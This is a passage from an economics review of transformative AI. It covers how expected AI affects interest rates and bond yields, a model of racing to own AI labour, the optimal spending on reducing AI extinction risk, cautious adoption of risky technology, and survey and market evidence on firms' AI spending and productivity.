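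The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed, as several earlier studies found it weak or even negative. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly, and found that higher rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. These periods overlap, so there are few independent observations, but surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave a similar result. All of this evidence comes from periods of ordinary growth, so applying it to growth of 30 per cent is an extrapolation.

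Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the further objection that the value of extra money depends on the kind of economic growth. People get less and less from each extra dollar if growth only gives them more of what they already have, but extra dollars may stay valuable if it brings medical treatments that do not exist today, and saving for those treatments then makes sense.

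### A race to own AI labour

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a reason to save more. On the day transformative AI arrives in this model, it takes over all human work, and productivity starts growing by 30 per cent a year instead of 1.8 per cent. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI that does their jobs. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

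share = (*k*/*K*)<sup>*λ*</sup> / [average of (*k*/*K*)<sup>*λ*</sup> over all households]

Here *k* is the household's capital and *K* is the average household's. The parameter *λ* sets how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. When *λ* is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its own labour. When *λ* is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer than everyone else gets 10 per cent more AI labour. At 2 it gets about 21 per cent more, and at 4 about 46 per cent more.

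Some invented numbers show the incentive this creates. Every household owns $100,000 of capital, and transformative AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving next year. If it does, each household will receive AI labour worth $1 million to it in today's terms. With *λ* at 1, a household that saves an extra $1,000 raises its share of the AI labour by 1 per cent, which is worth $10,000 if AI arrives. A 1 per cent chance of $10,000 is worth $100, a 10 per cent return on the extra saving, on top of whatever the capital earns in ordinary use.

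Every other household has the same incentive to save. If they all save an extra $1,000, each still owns the average amount, so the shares of AI labour do not change and the households have given up consumption without gaining an advantage. But any household that didn't save the extra money would fall behind, so they all save it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had agreed to hold back.

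The race raises interest rates because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends its money gives up the share it could have gained by holding capital, so it wants compensation. Maresca calculated the rates for two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

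| Forecast | *λ* | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 2 | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

When *λ* is 0 there is no race, and the one-year rate is close to normal because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. With a race, the one-year rate at least triples. It rises further under the Metaculus forecast, in which AI is more likely to arrive in the next few years. Raising *λ* above 1 adds little, probably because an extra dollar buys a smaller share once everyone has built up more capital.

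Households in the race start by saving about 80 per cent of what the economy produces. Without the race, they would consume more than they produce for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital because they expect to be rich. Maresca accepts that this savings rate is extreme and that obstacles the model leaves out would moderate it.

The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions, that wealth on a single day permanently fixes each household's share of AI labour and that the total amount of AI labour never grows. But AI runs on chips, which people could keep buying after transformative AI arrived. A household that was late could then catch up by buying more, so it would have less reason to save in advance. Maresca mentions a version in which households can build up AI labour by investing, but leaves it to later research.

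The model also gives all households the same wealth and beliefs, so the race changes nobody's relative position. If some households began richer and *λ* were above 1, their share of AI labour would exceed their share of wealth. Maresca also assigns everyone forecasts that, as the paper acknowledges, most people do not hold. The choice of *λ* matters most, and the paper supports it with an argument that wealth will help people secure AI, but no measurements. A government that shared out AI labour equally would bring *λ* to 0 and end the race.

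Some of the extra saving is useful because it builds factories and equipment. In a forum post about the model, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca notes that this saving would let people consume more later even if transformative AI never came, but makes no strong claim about overall welfare. The post also quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who expected companies to build too much computing capacity because "everybody's going to race".

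Such a race would make borrowing more expensive for a firm that merely uses AI. In Tewari's example, a deployment needs an upgrade capture of 0.48 to beat a pilot. If the later date is a year away, an interest rate of 16.34 per cent would raise that threshold to about 0.63.

### How bond yields have moved when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study how interest rates on United States government bonds change when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high or low. They use bond yields, the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price. The revised version of July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

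Bond yields fell around these model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which may be because outside experts often see a model early.

Because many other things moved bonds in those years, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For changes measured from three weeks before a release to three weeks after, the probability of a result this extreme occurring by chance was about 4 per cent, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. When they widened the window to six weeks on each side, the probability was 13 per cent, which is weak evidence.

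The pattern is clearer when releases that brought good news are separated from those that brought bad. Around 17 of the releases, Metaculus users brought forward their forecast date for general AI, and yields fell markedly. The corresponding probabilities were 0.7 per cent for the shorter window and 4 per cent for the longer one. Around the other 13, users moved the date back and yields showed no significant change. No single release explains the result, not even the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. According to its abstract, the first version of the paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. In the revised version, yields also fell on good news when the 2025 releases were analysed alone, though the estimate is less precise.

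Andrews and Farboodi agree with Chow and colleagues that beliefs about transformative AI should affect bond yields, but they found that yields fell in response to faster AI progress. The simple theory predicts that yields should rise, because faster progress should make people expect more growth or more danger.

Taken literally, the simple theory implies that each release cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. The total over 30 releases is about 1.5 points, which is a strange response to three years of progress in AI. Alternatively, investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance that AI ends humanity or makes everyone so rich that money stops mattering. Their estimate would have to have fallen by nearly 3 percentage points in total, so it must have been at least that high to begin with. Andrews and Farboodi find both figures surprisingly large and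 turn to other explanations.

A later paper by Maresca offers one of them. According to its abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth can rise from 2 to 11 per cent while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero. In this model, AI enriches households that own shares, while those that hold safe bonds may expect to lose wages and so want to save more. Maresca gets higher rates from another model, in which all households are alike. The effect of expected AI on interest rates therefore seems to depend on who expects to gain from it.

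Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of models whose developers keep them private and rose around the release of models that anyone can download. Who gains from each model may explain this, since a private model's profits go to its owner's shareholders. Other differences between the developers could also explain it.

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In that case the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it was mostly unchanged. They also mention research in which good news about future productivity leads firms to postpone investments they could not reverse, which would be the single firm's option to wait, exercised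 by many firms at once. Firms then borrow less, and rates fall.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, are debating how AI will affect interest rates. For now, a finance director cannot infer a forecast for AI from the bond market. Share prices are no easier to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while a risk of extinction lowers share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent movement around AI model releases in the wider American stock market or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several developers use.

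### How much a society should spend on protection

In the models above, people who fear extinction can only consume sooner. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, lets them pay to make it less likely. If *s* is the share of income a society spends on protection, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. The risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, which he puts at 1 per cent. For the value of life, he uses about $10 million per person, a figure American government agencies commonly use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society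 should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income on protection.

This shortcut treats effectiveness as fixed, although each extra dollar should do less than the one before. Jones's full model allows for that.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *δ*<sub>0</sub> | Chance of extinction if society spends nothing | 1% |
| *φ* | Share of that risk that money could remove | 0.5 |
| *ξ* | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 |
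| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| *V* | Value of the life remaining after that, in years of consumption | about 122 |

The figure for *V* is lower than 180 because a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years to live when the danger arrives, and because Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. The best share of GDP to spend each year then solves

e<sup>*as*</sup> = *aφδ*<sub>0</sub>*V*(1 − *s*)², where *a* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*)

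With the baseline values, *a* is 6.93 and the right-hand side is 4.23 × (1 − *s*)². Both sides equal about 3.0 when *s* is 0.158, so society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. Spending equal to one year's GDP halves the remaining removable risk, so total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

This sum would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. The result follows from the value placed on life. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this response was the right size.

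The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk depends heavily on the model's inputs. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3 per cent, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs. In 33 per cent of runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is not worthwhile if the initial risk is below about 0.24 per cent.

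The weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. Jones assumes a value and then varies it, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The shape of the curve relating spending to risk reduction is also an assumption. In the baseline, the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP, about $300 billion in the United States, removes only 0.7 per cent of the removable risk. The first few billion dollars in a neglected field might remove far more risk than this implies, and later billions far less. Some spending would then be worthwhile even if the risk were small, and the best total might be well below 15.8 per cent of GDP. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1 per cent of GDP, as straightforward to justify.

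Jones's calculation is for a whole society, and a single organisation has much weaker reasons to pay. Suppose a group counts only the benefit to its own members, who have average incomes, and nobody else is spending. With the baseline inputs, the group would spend nothing unless it included about 24 per cent of the people at risk, which is far more than any company does. Jones therefore thinks that AI developers, left alone, will almost certainly spend too little from society's point of view, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

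How much risk people will accept for growth depends on how much they value extra money once they are rich. Jones's slides summarise his 2024 paper, in which AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. If extra money loses value slowly, people should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, the limit drops to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people should accept up to 25 per cent, because without the cures they would die sooner from other causes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find their results extremely sensitive to how cautious people are. They nevertheless conclude that society spends significantly too little on AI safety, even on assumptions that make growth more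 attractive.

### When it pays to adopt AI slowly

A society can also protect itself by using a risky technology in fewer places until it knows more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to undo even if it harmed learning.

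As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without one, they would put the chance that the technology is dangerous at about 8 per cent.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

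*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *h* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*d* − 1) × *Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left-hand side is what the sector gains now, the new technology's output minus the old one's. On the right, *h* is the chance this year that disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain what the sector would then lose for ever, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Damage per unit of the new technology's output is *d*, the discount rate is *ρ*, and *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

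In an invented example, the old technology produces 1 and grows by 2 per cent a year, the new one produces 1.5 and grows by 3 per cent, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is dangerous, a 10 per cent chance each year that any danger is revealed, and a 50 per cent chance that switching back is then impossible. In that case *h* is 1 per cent, and the new technology is worth adopting only in sectors where *d* is below 1.22. After ten years with no danger revealed, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous would fall to 8.4 per cent and the limit on *d* would rise to 2.14. The best policy is therefore to start in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm and expand later.

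If the new technology grew by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the limit would fall from 1.22 to 1.11, and society would be less eager to adopt it. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology's power, and people who expect such large benefits later lose relatively little by waiting a few years for them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth can speed up adoption at first, by making the new technology better sooner, but eventually slows it.

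Private firms adopt too quickly in this model if they bear only part of the harm. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

All of this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024) makes the strongest reply, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slow adoption delays the discovery, and faster adoption may be the better policy, especially where firms can reverse it. In the example above, suppose the speed of learning were proportional to the share of sectors using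 the technology. If only a tenth of them used it, people would need a hundred quiet years to become as confident as full adoption would make them in ten. A summary of his argument, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that, unless people are very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it.

Gans also points to the harm from uncertainty about future rules. In one study he cites, patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a court case threatened to make more companies liable for faulty products.

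Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and for some dangers this is clearly right. Specialists can test in a laboratory whether a model would help someone design a pathogen, and nobody should release it to test this. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to learn from it. But researchers can find out how AI tutors affect children's learning only once schools use them, although they might learn nearly as much from a hundred schools as from ten thousand.

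## Data on what firms spend and get back

Most American firms spend very little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. The executives' median estimate of their firm's AI spending in 2026 was $35,000, and the mean was $8.3 million.

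### Why the mean is so far above the median

The mean is about 240 times the median because a few firms planned to spend enormous sums. Only a tenth of firms expected to spend more than $750,000. Baslandze and colleagues report a standard deviation of $153.5 million. For 700 answers averaging $8.3 million to vary that much, at least one firm must have planned to spend about $2.8 billion, nearly half of the $5.8 billion that all 700 planned in total. Without that firm, the mean would be no more than about $4.2 million.

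The mean is useful to a chip supplier or anyone else estimating how much money will go into AI. For a manager who wants to know what similar firms are doing, the median is more useful, preferably for firms of the same size. The median was $12,500 for firms with fewer than 500 workers and $300,000 for larger ones.

In a follow-up question, 183 of the executives divided their planned spending by type. Large firms expected 54 per cent to go on subscriptions, services and training, 31 per cent on developing or customising their own systems, and 13 per cent on hardware. Small firms expected to put an even larger share into the first category. That category covers both near-term use, such as a chatbot licence, and readiness, such as a course that teaches staff to test new models. Software that a firm develops itself could also serve either purpose.

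About 41 per cent of firms in the survey had not invested in AI in 2025. Of these, 42 per cent gave the immaturity of the technology as a reason and 33 per cent its uncertain capabilities, while only 7 per cent were unimpressed by it. One would expect these answers from firms that value the option to decide later. Most of the firms that had not invested must have expected to start in 2026, since 85 per cent of all firms expected to spend something that year. A firm that can cancel a subscription next month loses little by starting early, so the option value of waiting is small for the kind of AI that most firms buy.

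### Gains so far and gains expected

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some form of AI was in use at 69 per cent of firms, but 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 per cent. The executives forecast a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, almost five times as much.

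| | Baslandze and colleagues | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 734 financial executives, United States | Nearly 6,000 executives, four countries |
| Past gain in productivity | 1.8% in 2025 | 0.29% over three years |
| Expected gain | 3.0% in 2026 | 1.4% over three years |

The first survey found a larger productivity gain in one year than the second found in three. Much of the difference comes from how productivity is defined. Yotzov and colleagues define it as sales per employee. The figures from Baslandze and colleagues in the table are executives' own estimates of how much AI changed output per worker, which could include work that never led to a sale.

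Baslandze and colleagues also calculated a figure closer to sales per employee, from the executives' separate estimates of AI's effects on revenue and employment:

implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 per cent and cut its workforce by 0.2 per cent, the implied gain would be 1.2 per cent. On this measure, the average gain was 0.6 per cent in 2025, and executives expected 1.8 per cent in 2026. At least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain in 2025, which is much closer to what Yotzov and colleagues found.

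Executives report three times the gain that their own revenue and employment estimates imply. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that this is because revenue takes time to catch up, as in the productivity J-curve, and doesn't reflect some improvements in quality. As evidence of a delay, they note that the gain executives reported for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026 in each of four broad sectors. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so general optimism about AI could also explain the match.

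Two other explanations do not involve a delay. Competition may force a firm to pass its savings on to customers, so workers produce more but revenue per worker hardly changes. Or the time saved may never become output. If an accountant at an insurance firm finishes the monthly report in half the time, her manager sees her as more productive, but the firm will not sell any more insurance unless she does something useful with the time she saved.

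Every figure of this kind also depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI, which executives may not be well placed to make. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so they must judge most of its effects from what other people tell them. Both research teams point out that their respondents have a good record of forecasting sales a year ahead. That suggests general competence, but executives have had years of practice at forecasting sales and very little at isolating the effect of AI.

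The forecasts are also changing quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 per cent over three years, and around the end of the year they expected a rise of 1.9 per cent.

### Why these surveys reveal little about transformative AI

The longest forecasts in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues run to about the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues think AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then. If executives shared this view, many would presumably expect much more than a 1.4 per cent gain.

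However, the survey could not record very large expected gains. The highest answer was an increase of more than 5 per cent. About 12 per cent of executives chose it, and Yotzov and colleagues counted each of these answers as 7.5 per cent when calculating the average. An executive who expected productivity to double therefore counted the same as one who expected it to rise by 6 per cent. If everyone who chose the highest answer had expected a gain of 50 per cent, the average forecast would have been about 6.5 per cent.

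Sixty per cent of executives expected AI to have no effect on their firm's productivity over the next three years, which the upper limit cannot explain. So most executives either do not expect transformative AI by the end of 2028 or do not think it would affect their own firm by then.

Neither research team reports asking firms about preparing for AI much more capable than today's. Baslandze and colleagues had executives rate nine motives for investing in AI, from 0 for unimportant to 4 for extremely important. Improving production efficiency scored highest, at 2.9. Developing workers' skills, the motive closest to preparing for more capable AI, scored 2.0, but a firm might do that only to get more from the tools it already has. When Yotzov and colleagues asked which technologies firms expected to use in three years, they offered a list of existing ones, such as text generation and robotics,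 along with "other".

Surveys of spending also miss some of the resources that firms divide, such as staff and board time. A finance chief knows what the AI licences cost, but probably not how many hours the claims department spent reorganising its records or how much of the last board meeting was about AI. This omission is serious for small budgets. If a firm spends the median $35,000 on AI, and an employee who costs it $100,000 a year spends half her time preparing data, her data work costs $50,000, which is more than the entire AI budget.

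Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. A United States Census Bureau survey found that 18 per cent of American firms did in December 2025, whereas Yotzov and colleagues put the figure at 78 per cent. They attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording and the mix of firms and respondents. Baslandze and colleagues report that 24 per cent of the executives on their main panel took part in their survey, or 45 per cent of those who had answered any of the panel's surveys in the previous two years. Executives interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, which could also affect the results.

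### Investment after ChatGPT's release

The evidence Tewari cites that investment fell at firms exposed to generative AI comes from *Awaiting the prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues. A firm's workforce exposure is high if generative AI could do many of its employees' tasks, as in a call centre, and low if it could do few, as in a quarry. Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues attribute the fall to firms using their option to wait before investing, because they did not know how the new technology would affect them.

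The postponed investment need not involve AI. An insurer that had planned a new office for 400 claims handlers might well hold off if AI could soon do half of their work. Keeping the money would be a way to prepare for more capable AI, but it would not appear in any AI budget. If many firms did the same, the economy would lose investment before AI had replaced any workers. Reyes (2026) argues in *Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI is a hidden cost to the economy, one missing from the usual debate about productivity and lost jobs.

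Investment may also have fallen because firms started renting equipment they used to buy. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds little connection between how far large American companies have adopted AI and how much of their revenue they spend on buildings and equipment, and suggests that most of them use AI through cloud services. If a firm cancels an order for servers and subscribes to an AI service instead, its recorded investment falls even though it is not waiting for anything.

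The timing also makes the cause hard to isolate. Interest rates were rising steeply in late 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after expanding during the pandemic. Firms with high exposure tend to employ many office workers, so anything else that affected office-based businesses at the time could look like an effect of AI.

A third possibility is that exposed firms expected to lose customers to competitors with better AI. Such firms would have good reason to shrink and would not be planning to invest later. We would need several more years of data to distinguish this from waiting, by seeing whether investment recovers as firms learn what AI can do. If firms were waiting, investment should also have fallen most in assets that are hard to resell, such as specialised buildings.

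More recent data point the other way. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures a firm's exposure to AI by its "AI beta", the sensitivity of its share price to AI, as of September 2025. Among firms that had spent the same amount on buildings and equipment the year before, those with an AI beta one standard deviation higher went on to spend about 9.6 per cent more.

Both results could be right. A call-centre operator has a workforce highly exposed to AI, while a company that makes cooling systems for data centres may have few exposed workers but a share price that depends heavily on AI. The first has reason to postpone investment, and the second has reason to expand as fast as it can. The two events were also three years apart, so some firms may have stopped waiting by the time of the second.

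### Why lenders worried while shareholders gained

Bond prices offer another way to test whether AI made exposed firms' futures more uncertain. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, a related study by Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), examines credit spreads, the extra interest a company pays compared with the government on a loan of the same length. Lenders demand a wider spread when they think a company is more likely to default. The data cover bonds from non-financial American companies over two years on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

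After ChatGPT's release, credit spreads widened for firms with more exposed workforces, relative to similar firms with less exposure. The difference was nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Earlier research had found effects of 0.04 to 0.06 points from sudden uncertainty about government policy. Gandhi and colleagues found no such difference when they pretended ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. They also randomly shuffled the exposure scores among firms 1,000 times, and the real scores gave a larger effect than the shuffled ones.

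Shares in the same exposed firms rose after ChatGPT's release, so shareholders apparently thought AI had made them more valuable. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group stands to gain or lose. Lenders can never receive more than the firm owes them, while shareholders keep whatever is left after the firm pays its debts.

Suppose a firm owes $80 million and next year its assets will be worth either $90 million or $110 million, with equal odds. Lenders get their $80 million either way, and shareholders get $20 million on average. The firm then uses AI to reorganise its workforce, and its assets will now be worth either $160 million or $60 million, again with equal odds. The assets' average value has risen from $100 million to $110 million, and the shareholders' average return has doubled to $40 million. But lenders now have an even chance of getting only $60 million,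 so their average falls to $70 million and they will charge more for the next loan.

Other evidence supports this account. Option prices implied larger future swings in exposed firms' shares, especially downwards, and analysts disagreed more about the firms' earnings. Spreads widened most at firms that were already financially weak or depended heavily on labour, and less where ownership and executive pay gave bondholders more confidence in management.

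The finding is compatible with the fall in government bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi observed around AI model releases. Gandhi and colleagues compare firms with one another, so a general fall in interest rates would not affect their result.

The wider spread would add about $1.39 billion a year in interest on the $1.74 trillion that highly exposed firms owe on their bonds. Firms would pay the higher rate only when they borrow again, because the study covers bonds with fixed interest payments. A company with one standard deviation more exposure would pay about $80,000 more a year on a new $100 million loan. That would change few investment decisions, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to explain why exposed firms cut investment. The uncertainty that worried lenders is a more likely explanation, since it would also give managers a reason to delay investing.

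### What investors pay for protection

Share prices also provide some evidence about the value of protection, at least against the harms present AI can do. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared American companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. They used scores from before ChatGPT's release and left out technology firms to study companies that use AI rather than develop it.

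Over roughly two weeks around the release, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth of companies did 2.9 percentage points worse than expected, and shares in the highest-scoring fifth did about 1 point better than expected. The social part of the score accounted for this link between scores and returns, and its privacy and data security ratings mattered most. The link was much stronger among companies more exposed to AI. If investors had just preferred well-run companies during those two weeks, exposure to AI should have made less difference.

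Ceccarelli and Wang explain the result with a model in which AI occasionally causes a sudden loss, such as a data breach or a lawsuit over discrimination. The probability of such a loss is

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> + *η* × *z* × (1 − *s*)²

Here *z* is how much the company uses AI and *s* is how well it manages social risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The background risk is *p*<sub>0</sub>, and *η* sets how dangerous AI is in badly managed firms. Because of the square, the first improvements in management help most. Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the last term from 0.64 to 0.36, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it only from 0.09 to 0.01. The share prices fit this pattern. The worst-rated fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, but the better-rated groups differed little.

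Analysts revised their earnings forecasts similarly for companies with high and low scores. But the price of insurance against a very large fall in the share price rose more for companies that managed social risks badly. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were reacting to the danger of a rare disaster rather than to lower expected profits.

Their most relevant evidence about more capable AI comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The dismissal drew attention to disputes over safety without revealing anything new about what AI could do. Companies with low scores again did worse, mainly those with high exposure to AI.

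Later share-price movements are harder to interpret. In 2023 and 2024, an investor who had bought the low-scoring companies with high AI exposure and bet against the high-scoring ones would have made around 55 per cent. Ceccarelli and Wang regard this as a reward for bearing the risk of a disaster. But investors may equally have overreacted in 2022 and then corrected their mistake, or companies that spent less on protection may have done better because the feared disasters did not happen. Two years is too short a period to judge how much protection against rare events is worth.

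Other news also moved share prices during the original fortnight. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and share prices jumped. The study's controls for industry and company characteristics reduce the effect of such news on its results but may not remove it.

### Whether talk about AI predicts spending

Executives of listed companies discuss their plans with investors every quarter on earnings calls. After ChatGPT's release, the number of sentences mentioning AI on these calls rose more than fivefold. In the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024), Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues compared the calls with companies' annual reports and found no similar rise in spending on capital or on research and development.

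By 2025, the picture had changed for a few companies. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, scored each call by counting the positive and negative words in sentences about AI:

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all sentences in the call

A company counted as AI-positive if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for all calls since 2012. Almost no companies met this standard in 2016, but nearly a quarter did by the third quarter of 2025. Over the first three quarters of 2025, spending on buildings and equipment grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the rest. AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in this spending by listed American companies since early 2024, and investment by the others fell slightly.

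But the comparison is misleading about the typical AI-positive company. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to investment growth in 2025, and the largest 1 per cent of companies supplied 10 of those points. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres to develop AI and rent out computing power. For research and development, the largest companies supplied 7 of the 8 points. Many smaller companies that spoke positively about AI did not increase their investment much.

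The smaller companies may still have been sincere. If they rent AI, as the survey by Baslandze and colleagues suggests, their spending appears as revenue at a cloud company, which then builds the data centres. Kalyani and Li quote Alphabet and Amazon attributing their investment to demand from cloud customers. A small company's enthusiasm could therefore lead to investment that appears in another company's accounts. If demand falls short of expectations, the few companies that own the data centres will bear most of the cost of those left unused.

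Kalyani and Li compare sentiment and investment in the same period, so their results don't show whether one predicts the other. A company that has already ordered $10 billion of servers has good reason to sound positive about AI when it explains the bill to shareholders. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* does test prediction, using ChatGPT to score what managers say on earnings calls about their future capital spending. The scores predict actual capital spending for up to nine quarters. What executives say about their investment plans is therefore a much better guide to spending than their general enthusiasm for AI.

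Companies also focus more on the future when they discuss AI than when they discuss other ways of raising productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses about 490,000 calls by 5,198 American companies between 2000 and 2025. About 95 per cent of the discussion of AI and productivity was about future gains, compared with about 75 per cent when companies discussed productivity without mentioning AI, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. But these are mostly expectations about benefits, and a company can expect large benefits later without preparing for them now.

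### Separating present use from preparation

Suppose an insurer devotes $500,000 a year to AI. It spends $300,000 on an assistant that its claims staff already use, $120,000 on wages for people cleaning up old records, and $80,000 on wages for people writing tests for future models. In a survey, its finance chief might report only the $300,000, because the wages come out of other departments' budgets. The company's accounts would probably show no AI investment, since licences and wages usually count as running costs. If its share price then rose by 2 per cent, nobody could tell how much of the rise came from cheaper claims handling this year and how much from being ready for better models later.

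Company accounts are the most reliable source for how much the largest companies spend, but they classify spending by what a company bought. Alphabet reported capital spending of $24 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and said about 60 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and 40 per cent on data centres and networking equipment. These figures do not separate spending on serving today's customers from spending on training new models.

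Market prices are better for comparing firms. They can show that investors came to see one group as riskier than another after a particular event, as with the exposed firms' bonds. But a price combines everything investors expect over the life of a share or bond, so it cannot show how a company divided its budget.

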